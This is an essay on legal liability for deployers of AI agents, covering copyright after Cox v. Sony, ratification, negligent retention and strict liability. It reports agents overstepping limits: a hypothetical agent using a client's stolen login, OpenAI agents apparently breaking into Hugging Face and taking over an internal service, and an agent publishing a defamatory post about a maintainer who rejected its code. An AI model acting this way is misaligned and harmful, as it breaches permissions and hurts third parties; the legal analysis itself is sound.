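The lawyer's best chance may be in copyright itself. Direct infringement doesn't require knowledge or intent, but courts do expect some volitional conduct by the defendant, so a website usually isn't considered the copier when a user uploads a photograph. Suppose the shop's agent designs a flyer using a photographer's picture that nobody told it to copy. The shop could argue that it never chose to copy anything, and a judge could answer that it chose to run a machine that copies. That answer is more convincing if the shop left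 the flyer online after receiving a complaint about the picture, although federal judges in California have disagreed about whether ignoring complaints makes a company a direct infringer.

### How courts have used *Cox* since

The disagreement began six days after *Cox*, when a federal judge let a case against Twitter continue. The photography company Michael Grecco Productions had alleged that Twitter ignored takedown requests for 111 of its photographs. The judge reasoned that Twitter, not its users, controlled whether the photographs stayed up after the requests, so Twitter was actively displaying them. In a footnote, the judge distinguished *Cox* because Twitter had taken no action at all.

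Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, suspects that the judge in the Twitter case had written most of the opinion before *Cox* came out, and thinks an appeals court could reverse every part of it. In June another judge rejected a similar argument against YouTube. The Twitter ruling is therefore weak authority, but it shows how a court could avoid *Cox* by treating a decision to carry on after a complaint as the company's own act. Guy Rub, a law professor, expects judges mostly to work around *Cox* through related doctrines (*The Cox Shock*, 2026, on Goldman's blog).

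Model providers have already benefited from *Cox*. In April 2025, a New York judge let the New York Times and other publishers sue OpenAI for contributing to infringement by ChatGPT's users, partly because of "widely publicized" examples, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). The Times dropped that claim after *Cox*, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). In August, the judge also refused to let the newspapers add new theories against Microsoft, though Whitford's *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (2026) attributes this to their late request.

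The chipmaker Nvidia has been less successful. Authors complained that its toolkit for building language models included scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. Nvidia replied that the toolkit was a general-purpose platform, like Cox's internet service. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), the judge considered the scripts separately and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. The plaintiffs still have to prove this. But a provider can't assume that a product's lawful uses will protect every component shipped with it, and an agent add-on that does only one thing could be judged separately too.

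Another internet provider, Grande Communications, is testing how broadly *Cox* applies. It lost a similar case in the Fifth Circuit, but the Supreme Court set that judgment aside in April. In its July 29 *Letter Brief regarding Impact of Supreme Court's Decision in Cox Communications* (2026), Grande asked the appeals court to rule in its favour outright. The record labels, led by UMG Recordings (2026), argued that *Cox* had upended the Fifth Circuit's precedents and that the case should go back to the trial court.

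The Supreme Court cited *Cox* in a patent case, *Hikma v. Amarin* (2026). Amarin, a drug company, accused Hikma of using its label and marketing to encourage doctors to prescribe a generic drug for a use Amarin had patented. The justices unanimously held that inducement requires affirmative steps and that Hikma's statements were too vague. They added that encouragement can be implicit if it is clear to its audience. An AI company may therefore risk liability if its marketing hints at what its agent will do when nobody is watching.

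Trademark law is less settled. In July a federal judge in Washington, D.C., dismissed a claim against the landlord of an alleged infringer, noting that the landlord had neither encouraged infringement nor leased a building with no other use. The judge left open whether *Cox* applies to trademarks. *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* (Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it probably should, because judges developed both doctrines from the same common law. If courts agree, landlords like the one on Canal Street would have a much better defence, since deliberately ignoring counterfeiting is not the same as intending a tenant to sell fake watches. Frankfurt Kurnit reads the Twitter case in nearly the opposite way, concluding that *Cox* doesn't protect willful blindness to specific infringement.

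Every known application of *Cox* has been in intellectual property. A deployer sued over a stolen login would have to persuade a court to extend it to ordinary tort law. Thomas's main argument, which rested on his reluctance to add to a statute that Congress had written, is much weaker there because judges largely created negligence law themselves. They have also never required proof that a careless defendant intended the harm.

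## When does keeping an agent running count as approving what it did?

The print shop's owner didn't learn of Monday's order until Tuesday, so the client can't argue that she knew about or wanted the order when the agent placed it. But if she approves it once she knows about it, the law may treat her as having authorised it from the start, which is called ratification.

Most American courts use the rules in sections 4.01 to 4.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. These rules were written for human agents, and lawyers disagree about whether they apply to software, so it is easiest to start by applying them to a human purchasing clerk who did what the shop's AI agent did.

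### How a principal ratifies

The clerk must have acted, or claimed to act, on the owner's behalf. In a 2018 case about unwanted text messages, four companies were not liable because the firm that sent the texts was not their agent and had not claimed to be, according to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*.

The clerk placed Monday's order while logged in as the client, so the supplier thought it was selling to the client. DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the current Restatement as its Reporter, explains in *Ratification* that it lets a principal ratify an act even if the third party didn't know the principal was involved. English law doesn't allow this. Under California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025), jurors decide whether the agent "purported to act on behalf of" the defendant,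 so the owner's lawyer could argue that the clerk purported to act only for the client.

The owner must also consent to the order, in words or through conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption that she consents. In the Restatement's example, repeated in the Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019), a used-car dealer's salesperson defames a competitor on television without permission. The dealer ratifies the defamation by congratulating the salesperson on the appearance. In American law, a ratification can take effect even if the principal tells neither the agent nor the third party, so a message from the owner to her bookkeeper praising the free paper could be enough.

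Silence is harder to interpret. It can count as consent if others would reasonably expect an objection, for instance because the owner has always cancelled unwanted orders within the day. Keeping the clerk in his job is weaker evidence of approval. California courts can infer approval from conduct that is "inconsistent with any reasonable intention" except approval, but an owner who is appalled by what a clerk did may still keep him through the busy season.

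Approval is much easier to infer if she keeps the paper. California's instruction allows that inference when a defendant voluntarily keeps the benefits after learning of the conduct. Paper the shop had used up before she read the confirmation is not a benefit she chose to keep. The hour a day that the clerk saves her doesn't count either because, unlike the paper, it didn't come from the misuse. She would save that hour even if he never touched the client's account again.

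Keeping money from another source may not count as approval either. DeMott describes a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the cheque. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping that money. The court would not conclude this without further facts, because nothing the client had signed connected the payment with approving the settlement.

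Under section 4.07, the owner can't ratify only the part of the purchase that suits her. If she treats the paper as the shop's purchase, she is also responsible for how the clerk got it. Under section 4.02, ratifying normally ends her claims against the clerk for exceeding his authority, unless she accepted the order only to avoid a larger loss.

### How much does she have to know?

Ratification requires knowledge of the material facts. If the owner believes the client agreed to the order, using the paper doesn't bind her. Section 4.06 makes an exception for a principal who knows that her knowledge is incomplete and accepts the act anyway. An owner who chooses not to ask how he got the paper, and uses it anyway, accepts the risk of what she might have learned. Under the Restatement's comments, jurors may find that she made this choice if she knew facts that would have led a reasonable person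 to investigate but ratified without investigating.

This is easier to prove than willful blindness, because the client needn't show that she believed the worst. Some courts require plaintiffs to prove more. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification* (2025), requires a "conscious and affirmative decision to approve", made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". This is hard to reconcile with *Henderson*, which the same circuit decided six years before the instruction's latest revision. North Carolina takes a middle position in the UNC School of Government's *516.15 Agency* (2019). A defendant has no duty to make a reasonable inquiry, but jurors may treat him as knowing what a person of ordinary intelligence would have worked out.

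### The student loan audits

Of these cases, *Henderson* most resembles that of a company that monitors its agents, finds a problem and keeps using them. United Student Aid Funds (USA Funds) owned billions of dollars in student loans. It hired Navient to service them, and Navient hired debt collectors. Shyriaa Henderson, who had stopped paying her loans, alleged that collectors called her every 30 to 40 minutes on a number she had never given them. Federal law prohibits automated calls to a mobile phone without the recipient's consent.

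According to the majority opinion, USA Funds' audits of the collectors in 2000, 2009 and 2010 found that they had called borrowers on numbers the borrowers had not agreed to be called on. USA Funds noted "improper collection practices" and recommended corrective action, but the same collectors kept the work. It had asked Navient to fire collectors for underperforming, but never for making these calls.

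The judges held, two to one, that a jury could find that USA Funds had ratified the unlawful calls, either because it knew about them or because it knew enough to investigate and didn't. They contrasted USA Funds with home security manufacturers that had investigated complaints about their retailers' telemarketing and ended the offenders' contracts. They sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether USA Funds was liable.

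Judge Jay Bybee, dissenting, thought the audits showed disapproval. USA Funds had reported problems and asked for fixes, and Navient had sometimes withheld payment from collectors or sent them less work. The audit findings discussed in testimony concerned wrong numbers, and there was no evidence that the calls were automated. Bybee thought the majority was imposing strict liability on anyone who knew that violations happen in the industry. Manatt's *Possibility of Vicarious Liability for Lenders* reports that the court later amended the opinion but refused to rehear the case.

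Bybee has the stronger argument about what approval means, since a company that recommends corrective action isn't approving of the conduct. But a recommendation becomes weaker evidence of disapproval each year that nobody follows it up, especially if the company acts quickly when money is at stake. If a business logs its agent's misuse of passwords, opens a ticket and leaves the access unchanged, but replaces the agent within a day when it becomes slow, a jury can conclude that the business minded the slowness more than the misuse.

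Arguing ratification would do little to help Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology in its case against OpenAI. The plaintiff would need to show that OpenAI accepted the break-in at Hugging Face after learning of it, but OpenAI had begun stopping the runs before it found the stolen credentials. OpenAI did resume testing two days after it discovered that its agents had taken over an internal service, but OpenAI was the victim of that takeover.

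### Keeping the employee on

California cases about employers who kept an employee after misconduct are the closest precedents for the owner's decision to leave the agent running. Many of them involve sexual assault, which no employee commits on the employer's behalf, so the courts drop the requirement that the wrongdoer claimed to act for the employer.

A patient known as C.R. alleged that a nursing assistant molested her at a Los Angeles hospital in April 2006. According to her complaint, patients had reported the man's abuse, but the hospital refused to investigate, left him alone with women and altered records to hide the complaints. The trial judge dismissed her lawsuit. The California Court of Appeal revived it in *C. R. v. Tenet Healthcare Corporation* (2009), holding that failure to discharge an employee who has committed misconduct may be evidence of ratification. The court added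 that plaintiffs usually rely on this theory when an employer has ignored accusations of assault or another deliberate wrong by a member of staff, or has not looked into them. The court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and C.R. still had to prove them.

Other plaintiffs have had more success with ratification claims. Sylvia Ventura, a janitor, alleged that her supervisor had harassed and attacked her and that her employer had ratified the supervisor's conduct. A jury awarded her $100,000, according to Proskauer's *Ventura v. ABM Indus., Inc.* The California Court of Appeal (2022) ordered a new trial on a ratification claim by two patients whom an employee had sexually abused at a psychiatric hospital.

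But keeping an accused employee does not always count as ratifying what the employee did. In a May 2025 case, an appeals court rejected a man's argument that his former employer had ratified a supervisor's harassment by neither dismissing the supervisor nor sending him to training after the man sued. As Horvitz & Levy's *Employer's failure to terminate alleged harasser is not sufficient evidence of ratification* (2025) explains, an employer can ratify only misconduct that it actually knows about, and knowing of an accusation does not meet that requirement. A month later, in the California Court of Appeal's *Doe v. Transdev Services* (2025), a ratification claim over an alleged assault by a co-worker also failed before trial. Both decisions are unpublished.

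The May decision is hard to reconcile with Ventura's case, in which the employer argued that jurors should have been told a disputed allegation isn't actual knowledge, and the appeals court saw no error. The difference may be partly because Ventura had won ordinary compensation, while the man in the later case wanted punitive damages. Whichever approach prevails, the owner of an AI agent has less room for honest doubt than an employer facing two conflicting accounts of what happened in a storeroom, because she usually has a log. If she opened it and saw the client's login, she has more than an accusation about the order.

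People who argue from retention often overlook timing. An employer who keeps a man on after complaints can ratify the assaults already reported, but not one he hasn't yet committed. C.R.'s ratification claim therefore depended on what the hospital learned and did after April 2006. The earlier complaints better support her separate claim that the hospital was negligent to retain him.

Friday's order raises the same problem, and another part of agency law may help the client with it. DeMott cites a Restatement comment that a principal's acquiescence in similar past acts is relevant to whether the agent reasonably thought a later one was allowed. The owner's silence on Tuesday might therefore both ratify Monday's order and help to authorise Friday's. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz applies the same idea to software, suggesting that a user who repeatedly lets an AI agent perform a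 type of task without intervening may give it implied authority to continue.

### Punitive damages against employers

California Civil Code section 3294(b) restricts punitive damages against an employer for an employee's acts. The plaintiff must prove one of the following:

- The employer knew in advance that the employee was unfit and employed him in conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety.
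- The employer authorised or ratified the wrongful conduct.
- The employer was personally guilty of oppression, fraud or malice.

For a company to owe punitive damages, the person who knew, approved or acted with malice must be an officer, director or managing agent. Horvitz & Levy describe a company that failed to supervise an agent who committed fraud. The company had to compensate the victim, but an appeals court struck out $100,000 in punitive damages because the trial judge had not found that anyone senior took part in the fraud or approved it. In another case they describe, the manager who made the final decision to fire the plaintiff was senior enough, but the punitive damages were overturned because there was no evidence that he knew his subordinates had acted maliciously in recommending the firing.

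In the print shop's case, ratification would concern Monday's order and advance knowledge would concern Friday's. By Friday the owner knew the agent was unfit to buy paper unsupervised, and she had kept it running with the same access. She runs the business, so the client wouldn't have to identify a managing agent.

Read literally, however, the subsection covers "an employee", and software isn't one. Its restrictions will probably still protect companies that run AI agents. The National Law Review's *California Appellate Court Vacates $15 Million Punitive Damages Award* discusses a case about asbestos exposure rather than a rogue employee. The judges still searched the record for an officer, director or managing agent with the necessary state of mind and, finding none, threw out the award. They also held that the defendant's size didn't justify relaxing the burden of proof.

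### Can software be an agent in law?

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as requiring a person who consents to act for another. Under an official comment, a computer program can be neither an agent nor a principal and is treated as an instrument of the people who use it. If that is right, the owner has nothing to ratify, because the shop itself placed Monday's order using a machine that malfunctioned. The client could then sue without proving that the owner approved the order.

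*Agents Aren't Agents*, a 2026 position paper, also rejects the idea that software can be a legal agent. It argues that AI systems can't be loyal to one principal because trainers, hosts, providers and users all shape their behaviour. It concludes that when a service acts for a customer, the only plausible agent is the company providing it. A federal judge in California has similarly let job applicants sue Workday, which sells AI screening tools, on the theory that Workday was the agent of the employers using them.

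This would make ratification relevant again, with the provider in the clerk's place. Ratifying an act normally ends the principal's claims against the agent, so a shop that kept the paper might lose its claim against the provider for supplying an AI agent that steals logins.

The opposing view is that courts can apply agency law to software by analogy. The law firm Venable's guide to liability risks, *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will*, warns that even unauthorised acts may bind a company that later accepts them or leaves them unchallenged, but acknowledges that American courts have not squarely decided the matter. Riedl and Desai (2025) are more cautious in *AI Agents and the Law*. They stress that the threat of liability can't discipline software as it does human agents, but still find agency law useful because it has long dealt with instructions that don't cover every situation.

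Ratification applies to AI agents more easily than most of agency law does, because it depends mainly on what the principal knew and chose. She doesn't even have to tell the agent that she approves. Duties of loyalty, by contrast, require an agent that can owe them. The rule about silence is the exception, because the judges in *Henderson* relied on what the debt collectors would infer from the principal's silence. An AI agent may not infer anything from silence, although one that keeps notes on which orders went through may well repeat them.

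The choice between the two views matters most for contracts, where a deployer will want to argue that its agent exceeded its authority. For a wrong like Monday's, the client can get the same result with less to prove by treating the agent as a tool. Neither view helps a prosecutor much, because approving a crime after it is complete doesn't generally make someone guilty of it, and a tool's act is not evidence of its user's state of mind.

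### Approval, risk and profit

The owner's decision on Tuesday can involve approving Monday's order, accepting the risk of another one, or profiting from what the agent took. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others. An owner who is delighted with the free paper approves of the order even if she switches the agent off that afternoon. If she is horrified but keeps the agent running because she feels she can't manage the busy season without it, she accepts the risk without approving of the order. If she prints on the paper, she profits from the misuse, however she feels about it.

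Only an owner who is delighted with what the agent did endorses it in the ordinary sense of the word. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), distinguish condoning a wrong from being complicit in it. Complicity requires some contribution to the wrong, and someone who overlooks it afterwards has usually contributed nothing, unless the wrongdoer can count on indulgence next time. Software doesn't count on anything in the human sense, but tolerating an agent's misbehaviour can still help to cause more of it. OpenAI thinks that training agents while their old message board was still available reinforced their habit of improvising ways to make contact.

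Philippa Foot's work on killing and letting die distinguishes starting or sustaining a harmful sequence of events from allowing one to run its course. This distinction suggests that the horrified owner did more than fail to act, because she sustains what the agent does by giving it an inbox, a budget and a task every morning. She is therefore more responsible for Friday's order than a bystander would be, but this doesn't mean she endorses it, because people can sustain a process while hoping it will cause no harm.

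Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it. The horrified owner intends to take part in buying paper, not in misusing logins. She loses that defence if, by the following month, she has stopped budgeting for paper because the client's account will cover it. She is then relying on the misuse rather than just accepting the risk of it.

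An owner who only profits from what her agent did seems to owe something without being guilty. Daniel Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), argues that people who benefit from an injustice they didn't commit can owe something to its victims. On that view, the owner should pay for the paper even if she is blameless. The law of ratification goes further and treats keeping the benefits as evidence of approval. That is fair if she could easily have sent the paper back or paid the client, but less fair if she had no practical way to undo the order.

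A deployer that knows its agent's failure rate and keeps running it hasn't approved each failure, since it would still prefer the agent not to fail. Similarly, a carmaker knows that people will die in its cars and keeps selling them, yet nobody thinks it endorses the crashes. This is true even if the carmaker knows about a faulty brake, because it would still prefer the brake to work.

But the law can punish a seller that never endorsed the harm. In a failure-to-warn case against Monsanto that reached the California Court of Appeal (2025), jurors found that the company's officers, directors or managing agents had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The plaintiff didn't have to prove that Monsanto was pleased about the harm. The jurors awarded $325 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge considered out of proportion to the $7 million in compensation.

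The comparison with cars also understates the print shop's responsibility. Customers do the driving, and a carmaker neither gains from a crash nor endorses it. The print shop is more like a haulage firm whose driver steals fuel from a neighbour's pump. If the firm finds out, keeps the fuel and says nothing to the neighbour, it has endorsed the theft.

### The agent that attacked a programmer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun opened a request to add a small performance improvement. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026). The post, dated February 11, also accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls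 Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh quotes the operator's account at length in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported negative feedback after posting the link, the operator told it only, "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared, and the operator never explained why.

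Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. In the second case, ratification would be unnecessary because the operator would have authorised the post in advance or at least knowingly let it through.

Suppose, however, that the operator's account is true and the post was defamatory. Telling the agent to be more professional is mild criticism, almost the opposite of the car dealer's congratulations. It also shows that the operator knew something had gone wrong, and the agent's comment linked to the post. Under the Restatement's rule on incomplete knowledge, those facts should have led a reasonable person to read the post. But Shambaugh would still have to show that the operator then accepted the post, rather than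 being slow to act or indifferent.

Keeping the agent running for six days is weak evidence of approval, because an operator can do that when the rest of the agent's work is useful, or out of curiosity, as Shambaugh guesses happened here. Leaving the attack online is stronger evidence, because taking it down would have taken almost no effort and needn't have interrupted the experiment. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator did eventually apologise, but only on the condition that the experiment had "personally harmed" Shambaugh. There was also no obvious profit, unless a court counted the results of the experiment.

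The operator's earlier instructions would probably help Shambaugh more. They included "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me", and the agent's personality file contained an instruction not to stand down when it was right. A human assistant with those instructions could reasonably have thought that a sharp public reply was allowed, though perhaps not one containing false accusations. On that theory, the operator had authorised in advance much of what the agent did.

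The operator put other maintainers at risk by leaving the agent running for those six days. By luck, it apparently harmed none of them, as Shambaugh knows of no further attacks by the agent. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and its GitHub account then went inactive.

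## When is it negligent to keep a known hazard in use?

The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh may never have approved of its post. If the agent had harmed another programmer during the six days it kept running, that programmer could still have sued the operator for negligence, which requires neither approval nor knowledge. The programmer would have had to show that the operator owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the harm.

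A warning sign makes the next incident foreseeable. It also shows that the incident is more likely than the deployer had thought, and a reasonable person takes more care to prevent a likely accident than an unlikely one.

### How much care does a warning require?

In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) and the loss it would cause (*L*). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

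*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic.

Suppose that checking every order would take the print shop's owner $50 worth of time a week, and that each misuse of the client's login costs $4,000. Before Monday, she thinks there is a 1% chance that her agent is bad and would misuse the login every other week on average, and a 99% chance that it is good and would do so once in a thousand weeks. *P*, the chance of misuse in a given week, is then about 0.6%. The expected loss is $24 a week, so the checks aren't worth $50.

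Then the agent misuses the login. Bad agents do this 500 times as often as good ones, so by Bayes' theorem the chance that she has a bad one rises from 1% to about 83%. *P* for the following week rises to 42%, and the expected loss to about $1,670. Failing to check orders is now negligent, although the checks cost the same as before.

An alert that goes off almost as often for good agents as for bad ones hardly changes *P*. A real repair, such as removing the client's password from the inbox, brings *P* back down.

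Courts apply the test to the particular precaution that the plaintiff says was missing. Removing the password takes five minutes, so it would be worth doing even after a weak warning. The owner would lose an hour a day by switching the agent off, and once the password is gone the remaining risk may be too small to justify that. A deployer who changes nothing after a clear warning is usually negligent, though keeping the agent running is not necessarily negligent in itself.

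Even repeated incidents don't always make it negligent to carry on. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground near Manchester and hit a woman in the road. Batsmen had hit balls that far about six times in thirty years. The House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent, because the chance of hitting anyone was very small. But Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Lord Reid's remark that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". Reid would not have excused a substantial risk because it was difficult to remedy, so his test for such risks is stricter than Hand's.

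Jurors rarely have figures as precise as the print shop's. According to Lawfare, courts give great weight to whether the defendant broke a safety statute or fell short of industry standards and best practices. These standards are still developing for AI agents, so plaintiffs may have to rely on how the deployer responded to earlier warnings.

### Employees, dogs and brakes

An employer who keeps an employee after learning that he is dangerous can be liable for harm the employee later causes, even outside his job. Keeping him can also be evidence that the employer ratified his earlier conduct, but a claim for negligent retention concerns the later harm.

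The leading case is the Minnesota Court of Appeals' *Yunker v. Honeywell, Inc.* (1993). Honeywell had rehired Randy Landin as a custodian after he served five years in prison for strangling a co-worker. He then sexually harassed women at work, challenged a man to fight and threatened to kill another colleague. In 1988 he began threatening Kathleen Nesser, who asked her supervisor for help and then found a death threat scratched on her locker. Landin stopped coming to work, and eight days after Honeywell accepted his resignation, he shot and killed Nesser in her driveway.

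The judges held that Honeywell had owed Nesser no duty when it rehired Landin, because a maintenance job brought him into only limited contact with other people. His behaviour after that did create a duty, because it made violence against a colleague, and against Nesser in particular, foreseeable. A recent series of smaller incidents therefore mattered more than one terrible crime years earlier. The incidents didn't have to resemble the murder closely, as long as they pointed towards violence. A jury still had to decide whether Honeywell had responded carelessly and whether this had caused Nesser's death.

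The court's definition of negligent retention lists investigating, discharging or reassigning the employee as possible responses. A deployer can similarly investigate an agent, switch it off or restrict it, and has fewer excuses for not doing so. The judges worried about discouraging employers from hiring former prisoners and so hindering their rehabilitation, but that concern doesn't apply to software. It was also uncertain whether disciplining Landin would have saved Nesser, whereas switching off the print shop's agent on Tuesday would have prevented Friday's order.

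An employer can be liable without actual knowledge. In an opinion available from NMOneSource, New Mexico's Supreme Court applied the test of what the employer "knew or should have known". But under a later Minnesota opinion, published by Justia, the claim requires physical injury or the threat of it, so the print shop's client couldn't bring it there.

In 1889, Minnesota's highest court said that an employer has no more right to keep a dangerous man than a "dangerous and savage dog". The law is stricter for the dog's owner. In *May v. Burdett* (1846), the leading English case, a monkey bit Sophia May, and its owner objected that she had not accused him of carelessness. The judges held that she didn't need to, because the wrong lay in keeping the animal after learning that it was dangerous, however carefully he guarded it.

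American courts apply much the same rule to dogs. Until the owner knows or has reason to know that a dog has a dangerous tendency, the victim usually has to prove negligence. After that, the owner is liable even without negligence. Statutes in many states, including California, make owners liable even for a first bite.

Under the common-law rule, the harm must come from the tendency that the owner knew about. An owner who knows that a dog bites is strictly liable if it bites someone, but not if a visitor trips over it. The dog needn't have bitten anyone before. In *Collier v. Zambito* (2004), New York's highest court said that growling, snapping or baring its teeth might be enough evidence of the tendency. The owners in that case won because the only sign of trouble was that they shut the dog in the kitchen when it barked at guests.

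No court is known to have applied this rule to software. If courts extended it to AI agents, Monday's order would make the print shop's owner strictly liable for further misuse of logins, but not for a rude email to a supplier. An agent that had tried a client's password and failed would be like a dog that growls. But the tendency must be abnormal for that kind of animal, so a deployer could argue that an agent that breaks rules no more often than other agents has no such tendency.

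Manufacturers can also learn of a danger after selling the product. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the company found out soon after selling its 1953 Buicks that the power brakes could fail. It told dealers to repair them but didn't warn the owners. When one owner's brakes failed, he took the car to a dealer, where a mechanic forgot about the fault, drove the car and crushed a colleague's leg. Michigan's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn when it learns of a hidden, life-threatening defect shortly after sale.

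Earlier brake failures are evidence about every car with the same brakes. They remain relevant when the next accident happens to a different owner in a different place, as long as the same defect causes it. By the same reasoning, if one customer reports that an agent uses any password it finds, the provider has notice of a danger to everyone running that version.

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Products Liability* (1998), a seller must warn after sale if a reasonable seller would do so. That depends on how serious the risk is, and on whether the seller can identify the users, assume that they don't know of the danger and reach them with a warning they can act on. Providers of AI agents can usually identify and reach their customers easily because they have their account details.

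The *Restatement* is more cautious about recalls. It makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order requires the recall, or if the seller volunteers to carry one out and does it badly. California's jury instructions let jurors find a manufacturer negligent if a reasonable one would have recalled or repaired the product. California's rule is better for agents that run on the provider's own servers, because the provider can fix or disable them without retrieving anything from customers.

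While a company is still selling a product, its duties can grow with the danger. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a diet-drug case that Ramakrishnan cites, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court described a range of duties, from giving a warning to strengthening it to taking the drug off the market. A deployer could similarly move from telling its clients about a problem to restricting the agent and then to switching it off.

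### When the victim has lost only money

Most of these cases involve bodily injury. The print shop's client lost only money, and American courts recognise a duty to take care to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". If a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, existing negligence law may leave the customer with nobody to sue.

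Ramakrishnan's solution is to require developers to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. The same reasoning supports a duty on deployers not to keep such an agent running. Until courts accept such a duty, the client might do better to demand payment for the paper the shop kept, or to argue that the two businesses' existing relationship created a duty of care. Hugging Face would have a similar problem if its losses from the July breach were purely financial.

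### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose using objective standards like reasonable care much more widely. Many legal rules depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. Today's AI agents lack intentions in the human sense, so a company might avoid those rules by giving an employee's work to an agent. Ayres and Balkin think nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care this way. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would ask whether the people who design, maintain and use the AI system acted reasonably. They compare a deployer to an employer who must train and supervise staff with due care.

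They argue that the law considers people's actual states of mind mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man who had sent threatening messages had some awareness of how threatening they were. Without that requirement, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution. Software has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself for fear of prosecution.

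This argument is convincing for what the agent did on Monday, but less so for what the owner decided on Tuesday, because a court can examine what she knew and wanted. Ayres and Balkin make the same distinction for defamation. They would largely keep the ordinary rules when a person prompts a chatbot and publishes the answer, because that person has intentions. An owner who reads her agent's log and leaves the agent running has made a similar decision.

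The proposal would also greatly expand some statutes. California's computer crime law requires knowledge, but under the proposal carelessness would be enough if the intruder were an AI agent. That might be a sensible rule for compensating victims, though the legislature should adopt it rather than a judge. Sending someone to prison for carelessness would be much harder to justify.

### Is negligence enough?

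An agent can harm someone even when its deployer has taken every reasonable precaution. The victim then has no negligence claim, which is why Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents. The main alternative is strict liability, or liability without fault, which courts already impose for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite.

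Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants to extend strict liability to frontier AI (the most advanced systems). In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing these systems to blasting or keeping a pet tiger. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that courts deciding negligence consider only which extra precaution the defendant should have taken. If science can't yet predict or prevent a model's behaviour, the defendant hasn't failed to take any reasonable precaution, and courts don't review the decision to build or run the model.

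Ramakrishnan replies that doing something at all can be negligent if you can't do it safely, as the courts recognised in *Bolton* and *Lance*. This is right, at least after a warning sign, because the deployer then knows of the danger and can stop. A developer that told jurors it had released a model it couldn't control would invite punitive damages, and Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence.

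Others favour strict liability because negligence is hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a bill that would impose it for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. It argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, adds that jurors would no longer have to work out what reasonable care means in a new field. Porcaro's proposal might make a model's user and the company hosting it each liable for the whole loss. Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that threaten physical harm, not data theft or financial loss.

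Negligence law could deal with much of the difficulty of proving fault. Ramakrishnan would let jurors infer carelessness when an agent does something very like a crime, without further evidence about how the developer built or tested it. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that AI companies often say they can't know how a system reached a harmful decision. But in the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Lior says a court doesn't always need to find out. If a self-driving car runs a red light, that alone may be enough to show fault.

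Strict liability can also make developers too cautious, because they pay for all the harm their models cause but aren't rewarded for benefits that go to other people. They might stop a model from answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine, even if the answers helped far more people than they hurt.

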